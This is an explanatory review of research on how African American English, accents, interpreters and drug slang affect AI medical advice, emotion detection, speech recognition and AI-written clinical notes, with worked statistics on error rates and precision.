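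where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for length. A positive q for a negative adjective means that the model finds it more likely after the dialect version. AAE and Nigerian Pidgin came out worse than standard American English in all ten models. The models favoured standard Nigerian English over the American standard when the writer was a prospective tenant, but rated it worse as the relationship became more personal. Race or nationality alone can't explain that pattern, since both Nigerian varieties point to the same country. The social standing of a dialect seems to matter too.

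Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE tweets worse when shown both tweets in a pair together, although some other versions of Llama didn't do this consistently. If the same happens with medical messages, having a model rank a clinic's whole inbox would be riskier than having it assess each message separately.

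Telling the model which dialect it was reading made the ratings even worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming a person's race made the associations more favourable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more requests when the user said he was a Black man, but almost none when the instruction was in AAE. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may not apply to how people actually write. Still, these conflicting results are a good reason not to assume that adding a patient's race or dialect to the prompt will make a model fairer.

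### Real conversations before identical medical questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, directly tested the medical advice that models give. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a collection called PRISM that also records each person's ethnicity, age and gender. They placed each conversation before the same medical questions, as if the user had kept typing. One question was whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor. The models had to answer yes or no, and the team measured the probability of each answer.

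Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the 102 questions. Overall, it was more likely to advise Black users to seek care. Qwen3, the other model tested, also tended to recommend care more often to most non-White groups.

On average, Llama 3 advised Black users to see a doctor more often than White users, so this isn't evidence that the models under-treat Black patients. *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* (Lee, Chang and Yang, 2025) cites an Institute of Medicine report that African Americans are less likely to receive appropriate emergency care from human staff. But it isn't clear that Black users got better advice from the model, because Kearney and colleagues measured whether the advice was consistent, not whether it was right. The extra visit would waste Black users' time and money if the headache needed no doctor, but otherwise White users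 got the worse answer. The average could also hide individual questions on which Black users were less likely to be sent to a doctor.

The effect is easy to overestimate because "almost half of the questions" counts every statistically significant difference, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be significant. In the team's main charts for ethnicity and gender, the effects on yes-or-no answers are at most about 0.1 in log-odds. If a model is evenly split on a question, a shift of 0.1 raises the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 52.5%.

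For each symptom, the team also picked the duration and wording that left the model most uncertain, so its answer could easily change. That is a sensible way to detect a weak influence, but a model's answers would probably change less for clearly urgent symptoms, such as crushing chest pain, or clearly minor ones, such as a stubbed toe.

The earlier conversations differed in content as well as style. People had talked about their values, a controversial subject or anything they liked. The team controlled for which of these three tasks each person was given, but not for the topic they discussed, and some people may have stated their ethnicity outright. A user who had chatted about illness might get more cautious advice than one who had chatted about football, regardless of how they wrote.

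The study suggests that a user's earlier messages can influence medical advice, but it can't show what happens when someone describes a symptom in AAE. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so few of them are likely to have spoken AAE, and the question was always in standard English.

### The same health questions in AAE

Tonneau and colleagues addressed both limitations by repeating the conversation test with only US participants, using PRISM and a second collection. They found almost no average difference between Black and White users. Because they used different models and a broader set of questions, their finding doesn't overturn the earlier result for Llama 3, but it suggests that the result may not hold for Black Americans.

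They also used GPT-5 nano to translate 4,440 health questions into AAE. Each question combined one of 185 symptoms with one of 24 ways of asking whether to seek care. A native speaker checked all 546 components of the health, salary and legal questions and corrected only two. Even so, the timing in the translations isn't always clear. "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Because "done" marks a completed action, some readers might think the weight loss had stopped.

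The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. OLMo2's answers differed most between AAE and standard English. Across the health, salary and legal questions, its average outcomes (the share of "yes" answers or the suggested salary) ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher in AAE, so the dialect didn't consistently help or hurt the writer.

It is unclear whether the models changed their answers because they inferred that the writer was Black. When the team asked the models to guess each writer's race from the AAE questions, Llama guessed Black for 14.5% of them and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. OLMo2 never did, although its answers changed the most. It may have been responding to the grammar itself, or to the simpler style, since the AAE versions scored lower on a standard measure of reading difficulty. However, these guesses don't rule out a hidden association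 of the kind Hofmann and colleagues found.

How the researchers signalled a user's identity affected the answers more than which race they signalled. In a smaller repeat test, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72% and 92% of health questions, depending on which of eight conditions was used. The conditions included a name, an earlier conversation, AAE and no signal at all. Within most conditions, Black and White users got nearly the same answers. An audit that used only names could therefore miss an effect of dialect. Testing only dialect could also mislead, because an effect of style could be mistaken for one of race.

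The test is a limited guide to triage. Like the MIT tests, it didn't allow conditional advice, and each question contained one symptom and no history for a model to misread. The team also looked for differences between groups, so the results don't show whether any of the advice was unsafe.

Other medical studies address related questions but do not test whether AAE changes the advice a model gives. TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026) reports that a Mount Sinai team found no detectable effect of a patient's race on triage. The study examined race rather than dialect, and it could not rule out clinically important differences. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 play patients who speak AAE in six exam cases, which tests how well a model imitates the dialect rather than how well it understands it. In *Towards conversational assistants for health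 applications* (2025), ChatGPT wrote conversations between heart-failure patients who spoke AAE and a health educator who was supposed to use standard English. The educator sometimes slipped into AAE too, which patients could find disrespectful.

The case that AAE leads to worse medical advice therefore rests mostly on studies of exam questions, tweets, and judgments about jobs, crime and housing. Those studies are good reason to test medical systems, but they don't show how many patients would get the wrong advice.

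### Hearing anger, missing sadness

Misjudging a writer's tone may matter most in mental health. Word In Black's *The algorithm may not see you* (2026) describes a RAND survey in which Black youth were over five times more likely than white youth to ask a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly. More than two-thirds of the adolescents hadn't told anyone they used chatbots for this, so there may be nobody else to notice bad advice.

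Dorn and colleagues tested software that detects emotions in text, using 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English (AAE), they treated the judgments of Black annotators who speak AAE as correct. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few AAE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets with many AAE features as for those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in tweets with many AAE features.

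For depression, missing sadness is probably more dangerous than falsely detecting anger. SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often in the AAE tweets as in the others, and the other leading models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. Some of this gap may come from the annotators. Those who spoke AAE saw more sadness across all the tweets, and they alone labelled the AAE ones, so the models had more sadness to miss there. This can't explain the false anger, because the same annotators also saw more anger, which should have led to fewer false detections.

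The samples are small and old. Only three annotators spoke AAE, a quarter of the AAE tweets were judged by just one of them, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. The models also reacted more strongly to swearing than those annotators did. Patients may swear less when they write to a clinic, so the models may wrongly detect anger less often in those messages.

Depression may also show up differently in the writing of Black and White people. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) compared social media posts by matched groups of Black and White Americans. Frequent use of "I" is a well-known marker of depression, but it rose with severity only among White people. Models that predicted depression from language did fairly well for White people and poorly for Black people, even when the researchers trained them only on posts by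 Black people. Because the study compared races rather than dialects, such a screening tool could also be unreliable for Black patients who write in standard English.

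## Speech recognition and AI-written clinical notes

When a patient speaks, software has to transcribe their words before a model can interpret them. In a small study of home-care visits, speech recognition got more words wrong for Black patients than for White patients. In another study, two systems misrecognized almost every "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" that answered a clinical question. Researchers haven't found that an accent alone makes the finished note worse, but their tests were too small to rule it out, and they didn't test dialect grammar.

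### From sound to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes an AI scribe as a chain of stages, each working only from the previous stage's output. First, a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts it into numbers. This stage loses anything the patient doesn't say aloud. If a patient points to one knee and says "it hurts here", the scribe can't identify which knee.

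Speech recognition then turns the numbers into a transcript. More than one sequence of words may fit the same sounds, especially when people talk fast or over each other. The software chooses a sequence that fits both the sounds and the patterns in its training data. This could cause errors for dialect speakers, because a phrase that is common in their community may be rare in that data. For example, a system might change "my chest be hurting" to "my chest is hurting" and remove the clue that the pain comes and goes.

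The software also has to identify who said what. If it gets this wrong, a doctor's question can become a patient's statement, even when every word is transcribed correctly. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another draft included a discussion of somebody else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to talk about.

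Next, a language model writes the draft note from the transcript, following instructions about format. It has to leave out most of the conversation, and it sometimes adds things. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations.

Finally, the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. Kuhn warns that clinicians may check a note less closely if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. A note based on a wrong transcript will usually read as smoothly as one based on a correct transcript.

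### How one word can reverse a finding

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the transcript with a careful human one and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). They then divide the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

$$\text{Word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a patient says, "I got dizzy at church this morning and had to sit down for a minute but I didn't fall out." That is 20 words, and "fall out" means faint. Here are two invented transcripts of the sentence:

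| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "I got dizzy at church this morning and had to sit down for a minute but I **did** fall out" | 1 substitution | 1/20 = 5% |
| "I got dizzy at **the** church this morning had to sit down for **one** minute but I didn't fall out" | 1 insertion, 1 deletion, 1 substitution | 3/20 = 15% |

The second transcript has three times the error rate of the first, but a doctor reading it would still understand what the patient meant. The first wrongly records that the patient fainted. If a patient speaks 1,200 words during a visit, one wrong word like this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate.

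Real systems make this kind of mistake. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 studies, lists "one" for "none" among the typical errors in radiology reports. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the AI scribe had dropped "null".

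### Black and White patients talking to home-care nurses

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested four speech recognition systems on real conversations between patients and nurses in New York City. The systems were Amazon's general transcription service, Amazon's medical one, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Wav2Vec 2.0. The patients were mostly older people receiving care at home, and both speakers wore small microphones.

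The abstract mentions 35 patients, but the error rates come from only ten of them, five Black and five White. The team chose the ten longest recordings with an engaged patient and little background noise, then transcribed them by hand. This produced 860 utterances, or stretches of speech, from the patients. Wav2Vec had a median error rate of 91%, so the team dropped it from further analysis. These are the medians for the other three:

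| System | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper | 72% | 75% |

The gap was 17 points for both Amazon systems. For Whisper, it was small enough to be due to chance.

With five people in each group, one or two patients who mumbled or had a weak voice could explain much of the difference. But the result fits an earlier study of commercial systems, cited by Zolnoori and colleagues, in which error rates for African American speakers were nearly double those for White speakers.

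The error rates are very high for both Black and White patients, but they include words that a system recognized correctly and wrongly assigned to the nurse, which counted as missing from the patient's speech. Zolnoori and colleagues give this as the main reason for the high error rates on short utterances. Amazon's general system averaged an 86% error rate on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than 11. Short answers probably don't explain the racial gap, however, since Black and White patients both averaged about 13 words per utterance.

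The general system's transcripts also contained too few negation words, mostly for Black patients, while the medical system's tended to contain too many. Either error could reverse a finding, but the team counted the words without checking whether any symptom had changed from absent to present.

Amazon's medical system missed 10 of 21 medical names, such as "Tylenol" and "Xanax", while the general one missed 13, but the medical system was worse at almost everything else. Zolnoori and colleagues think this is because it was trained on the speech of health professionals, while the general system was trained on everyday speech. A clinic that buys the medical version may therefore get a worse record of what its patients say. The results did not all favour White patients, since both systems got more names of drugs, people and places wrong for them than for Black patients, although there were only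 73 such names.

The team attributes the racial gap largely to a shortage of African American English in training data. Some speakers of the dialect drop "r" after a vowel, simplify groups of consonants, or use "d" or "t" for "th", as in "dis" for "this". Zolnoori and colleagues also mention grammatical features such as the habitual "be", a dropped past-tense "-ed", and multiple negatives, as in "I don't know nothing".

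This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers grouped patients by race and did not report which of them spoke African American English or which of its features preceded an error. Pronunciation could explain all the errors, or the systems could be replacing unfamiliar grammar with more common phrasing. Researchers could test this by having the same people read standard English sentences aloud and then talk freely. If errors were just as frequent in the read sentences, pronunciation would be the more likely cause.

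### When "mm-hm" means yes

A patient asked about a penicillin allergy might answer only "mm-hm" or "uh-huh" for yes, or "uh-uh" for no. In *Mm-hm, Uh-uh*, Tran, Latif and colleagues (2023) tested whether Google's and Amazon's systems for clinical conversations could recognize these sounds. Two native English speakers worked from transcripts to re-enact 36 Michigan primary care visits in a sound studio.

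The visits contained 135,647 words, of which 3,284 were sounds like "um" and "mm-hm". Most were fillers or signs that someone was listening, but 76, about two per visit, conveyed clinically relevant information. Patients made all but one of these 76. Google's system got 94.7% of them wrong and Amazon's got 98.7% wrong, although both had error rates of about 12% on ordinary words. Both systems misrecognized all 57 cases of "mm-hm" and all six of "uh-uh". Because the 76 sounds made up less than 0.06% of everything said, a buyer who looked only at the overall error rate would not notice these errors.

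Tran and colleagues found no clinically relevant "yes" transcribed as a "no", or the reverse. In almost every case, the answer lost its meaning. Amazon's system usually deleted the sound, so the transcript might contain "And your dad had lung cancer?" with no reply. The model that writes the note would then have to leave out the father's cancer or guess the answer.

Google's system usually substituted another sound, and the study may overstate this problem. Across all the recordings, the system's most common replacement for "mm-hm" was "um-hum", which many readers would take as a different spelling of the same sound. A modern language model might well interpret it as a yes. That wouldn't help where Amazon's system deleted the sound, or where a patient's "mm-hm" was transcribed as "is it".

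Tran and colleagues expect worse results in real clinics, which are noisier and have patients with a wider range of accents. That seems likely, although people reading "uh-uh" from a script may say it less clearly than patients who mean it. The systems date from November 2021. Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* tests several much newer ones, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, but on doctors' dictations, which would rarely contain a patient's "mm-hm". Tran and colleagues suggest that clinicians confirm the answer aloud, for example by saying "So you are allergic to penicillin", to give the scribe a full sentence to record.

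### Accents in simulated consultations

An accent is a way of pronouncing words, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. A patient from Glasgow might say "I have a headache" in a Scottish accent, or "I've a sair heid", which also uses Scots words. A system could handle the first sentence well and the second badly. Most studies of medical speech recognition test only accent.

*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI scribe in a simulated consulting room in Bristol. The researchers took five consultations, corrected the transcripts by hand, and had synthetic voices read them, giving either the patient or the doctor an American, Chinese, Indian, Irish or Scottish accent. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded the patient's part. The researchers then compared each of the scribe's notes with the transcript and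 counted omissions, inaccuracies and invented details.

Accent made no detectable difference to errors. The p-value for patients' accents was 0.85, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 85% of the time. Most errors were omissions, whatever the accent.

This useful result doesn't show that accents are harmless. The study had only five notes with an accented patient for each synthetic accent, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The voices were also chosen to be intelligible, and all the speakers used the same words. The transcripts did contain some accent-related mistakes, including misheard final sounds that affected negation, as when "can't" becomes "can". These were apparently too rare, or too easy to correct from context, to change the number of errors in the notes. Counting errors would also give a lost "not" the same weight as a trivial omission.

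In a separate test of communication style, professional actors performed four consultations in each of five personality types, such as extraverted or anxious. Notes for extraverted patients had the most errors, with a median of 3.5 per note, and those for conscientious patients had the fewest, with 1.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but with four consultations per type, only a very large difference would have been.

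Speech impairments had a clearer effect. The scribe transcribed recordings of people with a cleft palate almost perfectly, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly drops or swaps certain sounds. These recordings weren't medical conversations, so the team tested only the transcripts, not the notes. On this evidence, a clinic could reasonably switch the scribe off for some patients, but not for everyone with a speech impairment.

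### Eleven scribes against human note-takers

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a larger comparison. A team from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of the same five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organization and other qualities without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

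The human notes scored higher on average in all five visits. Awesome Capital (2026) gives these scores for four of them, out of a maximum of 50:

| Visit | Human notes | AI notes | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | Yes |
| Chest pain, with patient and clinician in masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | Yes |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 | Yes |
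| Pharmacy visit, patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | No |

The accented patient's visit had the smallest gap of the four. Noise had a much larger effect. Similarly, in another simulation, BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025), background noise noticeably increased omissions. For many patients, moving the microphone or closing the door may help more than software trained on their accent.

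However, the study wasn't designed to measure the effect of accent. Nobody recorded the pharmacy visit again with an unaccented patient, so its small gap could reflect an easier conversation. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits included accented speech, and only three people wrote notes for each visit. With so few human notes, a three-point difference could easily be real but not statistically significant. TechTarget reports that the accented speakers were non-native English speakers, so the study provides no evidence about regional or ethnic dialects of English.

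The scores also measure a note's general quality better than its safety. A well-organized note with one reversed allergy could score higher than a rambling one with every fact right. Raters can also disagree a great deal on this scale. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The 23-point gap in the noisy visit is too large for such disagreement to matter much, but the disagreement is another reason not to rely on the three-point gap in the pharmacy visit.

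In real consultations, switching languages may be a bigger problem than accent. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that the quality of a scribe's summaries did not differ by patients' age, background or education, but that the summaries were worse when patients switched between languages during the visit. Patients who do this are common in many places, yet most published evaluations of scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, according to *Beyond Time Saved*.

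### When the interpreter makes the mistake

An interpreter adds another step, because the scribe records both the patient's words and the interpreter's version of them. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two don't match. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, clinician and interpreter. The script contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and the team played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

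Scribe A carried 11 of the 20 errors into its notes and scribe B carried 12. These are some of the errors:

| What the speaker said | What the interpreter said | Scribe A's note | Scribe B's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: I don't hear well, and my right ear rings | My right ear rings | Ringing, "no other hearing problems" | Ringing |
| Parent: he coughs at night and wheezes | He coughs at night | Cough and wheezing | Cough |
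| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Patient denies both | Patient denies both |
| Clinician: use the cream for no more than 10 days | Use the cream | No time limit | No more than 10 days |
| Clinician: two extra-strength Tylenol every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours |

The scribes usually followed whichever version was in English. When the interpreter mistranslated a patient, the English was wrong, and the error reached the notes in 18 of 20 cases across the two scribes. When the interpreter mistranslated the clinician, the clinician's own English was correct, and the error reached the notes in only 5 of 20 cases. The preference for English doesn't explain every result, since scribe A recorded wheezing that came up only in the parent's Spanish.

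The study measures whether the note contains the error, but a low score doesn't always mean the patient is safe. In the Tylenol case, both notes gave the right dose, but the patient had heard the wrong one. Two 500 mg tablets every four hours is 6 grams a day, well over the usual adult limit of 4 grams. A doctor who later read the note would have no reason to suspect a problem. An ideal scribe would flag the mismatch between the Spanish and the English, which would protect the patient as well as the record.

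Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. Both notes recorded that the patient had none, although nobody had asked the patient about them in Spanish. The clinician would probably approve that line because it matches the question they asked.

These errors were scripted, so the 55% and 60% don't show how often notes of real interpreted visits contain mistakes. Rabotin and colleagues had only the final notes, so they couldn't tell whether a scribe had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but not used it in the note.

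### Repairing the transcript with a language model

One possible remedy is to have a language model correct the transcript before anyone uses it. *Accents Still Confuse AI* (Fatapour and colleagues) tested this on clinical texts spoken by native and non-native speakers of English. Whisper and WhisperX, a tool built on it, both made significantly more errors with the non-native speakers. Correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy.

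A correction model like this relies on context. If a transcript contains "I've had a bad coffee for two weeks and it's worse at night", the model can infer that the patient said "cough". Context helps much less when the wrong word makes sense. For example, nothing in "I did fall out" suggests a missing "not".

Correcting a transcript with a language model can also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* contrasts two mistakes. Any dentist would notice that "the upper left K9 is measly angulated" is wrong, but "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine" looks fine and could lead someone to treat the wrong tooth. After a model has tidied the grammar, the text may read so well that clinicians overestimate its accuracy and miss such a swap.

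The method may also work better for some accents than others. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, Adedeji (2025) studied medical transcripts from Africa, Europe and North America and found that language models had both potential and limitations as correctors. With dialect speakers, the model may also treat grammar that is correct in their dialect as a mistake. If a patient says "she done took her pills" and the model changes it to "she's done with her pills", it has introduced an error that the speech recognition didn't make. Fatapour and colleagues tested accents, so their result doesn't show how often this would happen.

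### Errors that get past the clinician

Draft notes often contain errors. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 31.3% of 565 drafts contained at least one mistake that two AI reviewers tried and failed to explain away. Many of the mistakes concerned allergies and medicines. The rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are, and ranged from 28% to 97% on a sample of the same notes. Hospitals therefore can't compare two AI scribes using error rates from different studies.

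Doctors who checked their own drafts found fewer serious problems. Medical Economics (2026) describes an evaluation in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months. They reviewed 356 notes and found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They judged 94.7% of the notes free of significant errors, though they may have missed some.

Those figures describe drafts. Counting the errors that remain in signed notes would require comparing the notes with recordings of the visits. The evidence so far comes mostly from patients who read their own records. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 accounts from the public and describes multiple errors that patients noticed but a health professional had missed. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected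 it, but the patient called the experience very traumatizing.

The Next Web gives other examples from Healthwatch England's findings. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

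These cases show that mistakes reach records and patients, and can cause distress. They don't show how common such mistakes are, because people who have had a bad experience are more likely to send in a story. They also don't show that anyone took the wrong medicine. Atiku and colleagues found little research linking the accuracy of speech recognition to patient safety.

It is also unknown whether uncorrected errors are more common for some speakers than for others. In interviews, eight clinicians linked transcription mistakes in their drafts to causes such as accents or unclear audio, but they had caught these mistakes. Patients told Healthwatch England they worried that scribes would misrecord people with regional accents, people who speak English as a second language and people with communication difficulties. One patient with a communication disability said that the AI-written notes didn't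 reflect what they had meant to say.

If those worries are justified, relying on patients to spot errors would work worst for the people who most need errors caught. Someone who needed a Spanish interpreter at the visit may not be able to read the English note, so a parent like the one in the wheezing case might not notice that a symptom is missing.

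## Street names for drugs

A street name for a drug can be ambiguous even in a perfect transcript, because many of these names are ordinary words. "Smack" can mean heroin or a slap, "lean" can mean a drink containing codeine or slim, and "blues" can mean oxycodone pills, a kind of music or sadness. In social media posts, language models tell these meanings apart far better than word lists do. Nobody seems to have tested whether the models do as well when a patient uses the same words to ask for medical help.

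### A missed overdose or a false record

Suppose a patient writes, "I took two blues and can't keep my eyes open." A model that misses the reference to opioids may offer advice about tiredness to someone whose breathing is slowing down. If another patient writes, "I've had the blues since Mum died, and I lean on my sister a lot," a model that looks for drug terms could mistake "blues" and "lean" for drug names and record two kinds of opioid use for someone who has never taken either.

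A false record of drug use can stay in a patient's file for years. de Vries and Schaub (2026), in *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, warn that disclosing substance use can affect a person's job, insurance, parental rights and legal position. They are writing about people who do use drugs, but an employer or a court could treat a mistaken entry the same way. A doctor who believes the entry might also hesitate to prescribe strong painkillers.

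The ambiguity is often deliberate. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* that people choose such terms to get past surveillance and censorship. That gives them a reason to invent new names once the old ones become well known.

### Word lists and models on the same posts

Public health researchers search social media for early signs of changes in the opioid crisis, which killed more than 55,000 people in the United States in 2024. They usually keep only posts that contain a word from a list of drug terms. If they include "smack", they also collect posts about hitting someone, but if they leave it out, they miss posts that use the word to mean heroin.

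Carpenter and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three tasks. In the first, the models judged tweets containing "fenty", "smack" or "lean". In the second, they looked for opioid-related tweets without being given a specific word. In the third, the researchers replaced real slang with made-up names. The prompt described the model as "particularly hip with online slang" and told it to reason about each tweet before answering yes, no or unsure. One researcher's labels served as the answer key.

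The second task used tweets by people in New York and California. Of the 4,062 that the researcher labelled, 114 concerned opioids. Six existing word lists found between 5% and 39% of these, while the models found between 69% and 97%. Only one list included "norcos", a brand of hydrocodone pills, and two lacked even "fentanyl" and "opioid".

When a list did flag a tweet, the flag was usually correct. Four of the six lists had higher precision (the share of flags that are correct) than any of the models. The exception was the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list, which includes many ambiguous terms; only 5% of its flags were correct.

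Some of the models' apparent mistakes may have been labelling errors by the researcher. For example, all four models flagged a tweet mentioning "actavis" that the researcher had labelled as unrelated to opioids. The company Actavis used to make the codeine cough syrup in lean, and the team concluded that the models were probably right. A second researcher also labelled 2,000 of the tweets, and the two researchers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.56).

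### Why most of Gemini's "smack" flags were wrong

Twitter's one-percent sample for September 2022 contained 5,895 tweets with the word "smack". Only 28 of them concerned opioids, or about one in 210. These are the results for each model, with the simplest possible word list for comparison:

| Method | Opioid tweets found, of 28 | Other tweets flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23 | 9 | 71.9% | 82.1% |
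| GPT-5 | 25 | 5 | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 8 | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 45 | 37.5% | 96.4% |
| Flag every "smack" | 28 | 5,867 | 0.5% | 100% |

Gemini missed only one opioid tweet, but 45 of its 72 flags were wrong. It had wrongly flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the other tweets. There were just so many of them that even this low rate produced more false alarms than correct flags. The general relationship is

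$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where *r* is recall, *f* is the share of unrelated messages that the model wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of messages that really concern the drug.

The proportion of flags that are right depends heavily on *p*, the share of tweets that concern opioids. Gemini wrongly flagged 1.3% of the unrelated tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a makeup brand, compared with 0.8% for "smack". Yet 86% of its "fenty" flags were right, because 37 of the 492 "fenty" tweets concerned opioids.

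The same model could therefore be reliable in one clinic but not in another. If half the messages containing "smack" at an addiction service were about heroin, and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, about 99% of its flags would be right. At a children's clinic, where "smack" would nearly always mean a blow, most of its flags could be wrong. This difference wouldn't show up in the model's accuracy. On the "smack" tweets, a program that never flagged anything would have been more accurate than Gemini, with 28 mistakes to Gemini's 46.

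Only 20 of Gemini's 45 wrong flags were clear misreadings, on tweets that the researcher had labelled as unrelated to opioids. The researcher had labelled the other 25 tweets "unsure", which the scoring counted as unrelated. If all 25 were about heroin, Gemini's precision would be 72%. The two GPT models' wrong flags were all on tweets that the researcher had labelled "unsure".

### The "lean" tweets nobody checked

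"Lean" was so common that the team tested only GPT-4 on tweets containing it and labelled only some of those tweets. GPT-4 flagged 395 tweets, of which 199 concerned opioids. It found 84% of the opioid tweets that the researcher had identified, but probably a much smaller share of all the opioid tweets.

The researcher had checked every tweet that GPT-4 flagged but only 1,284 of the rest, about 2%. Seven of those 1,284 were about opioids. At the same rate, the 57,052 unchecked tweets would contain about 310 more, and GPT-4's recall would fall to about 36%. This estimate is very rough because it is based on seven tweets, but Carpenter and colleagues' comment that labelling everything might "slightly change" the results looks optimistic for this word.

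The second task has a similar weakness, since the team again checked every tweet GPT-4 flagged but only a sample of the rest. The results for "smack" and "fenty" are more trustworthy because the researcher labelled every tweet.

### A name the model has never seen

A word list can't include names coined after it was compiled. To test whether a model could recognize a new name from context, Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 others that used the same eight slang words in ordinary senses. They replaced each slang word with a Pokémon name.

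Before the replacement, the models classified 90% to 100% of the tweets correctly. Afterwards, their average precision was 0.981 and recall 0.587. The average model therefore recognized about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and wrongly flagged only one or two others. The Drug Enforcement Administration's list caught nearly all the opioid tweets before the replacement and 10% after it.

The precision is high partly because half of the tweets concerned opioids. If the new name referred to a drug as rarely as "smack" does on Twitter, well under a quarter of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

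Finding 59% of the tweets is very useful to people who monitor drug trends, because a few examples are enough to reveal a new name that they can then search for. But if a patient sends a single message and the model misses the drug name, there are no other messages to find it in. Even when the model recognizes that a word refers to an opioid, the doctor still needs to know which one it is and how strong it is.

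A model can sometimes give safe advice without knowing the drug's name. Someone who took an unfamiliar pill and can hardly stay awake needs urgent help whatever the pill is called. The risk is greater with a message such as "Is it OK to have a drink after two of these?", where the answer depends on the drug and there is little context to identify it. A model should ask what the pill is, but this test didn't examine whether models do.

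### Posts are not consultations

These results weaken the claim that current models can't read drug slang. All four models are older than the best ones of late 2026, yet they could usually tell from a single short tweet whether "smack" meant heroin or a slap.

But the prompt told the models to expect slang and asked about opioids, whereas a triage model has to notice the drug while considering every other explanation for a symptom. The models also only had to label the tweets, not give advice. A model could correctly identify "blues" as oxycodone and still make a decision error, such as telling the patient to sleep it off.

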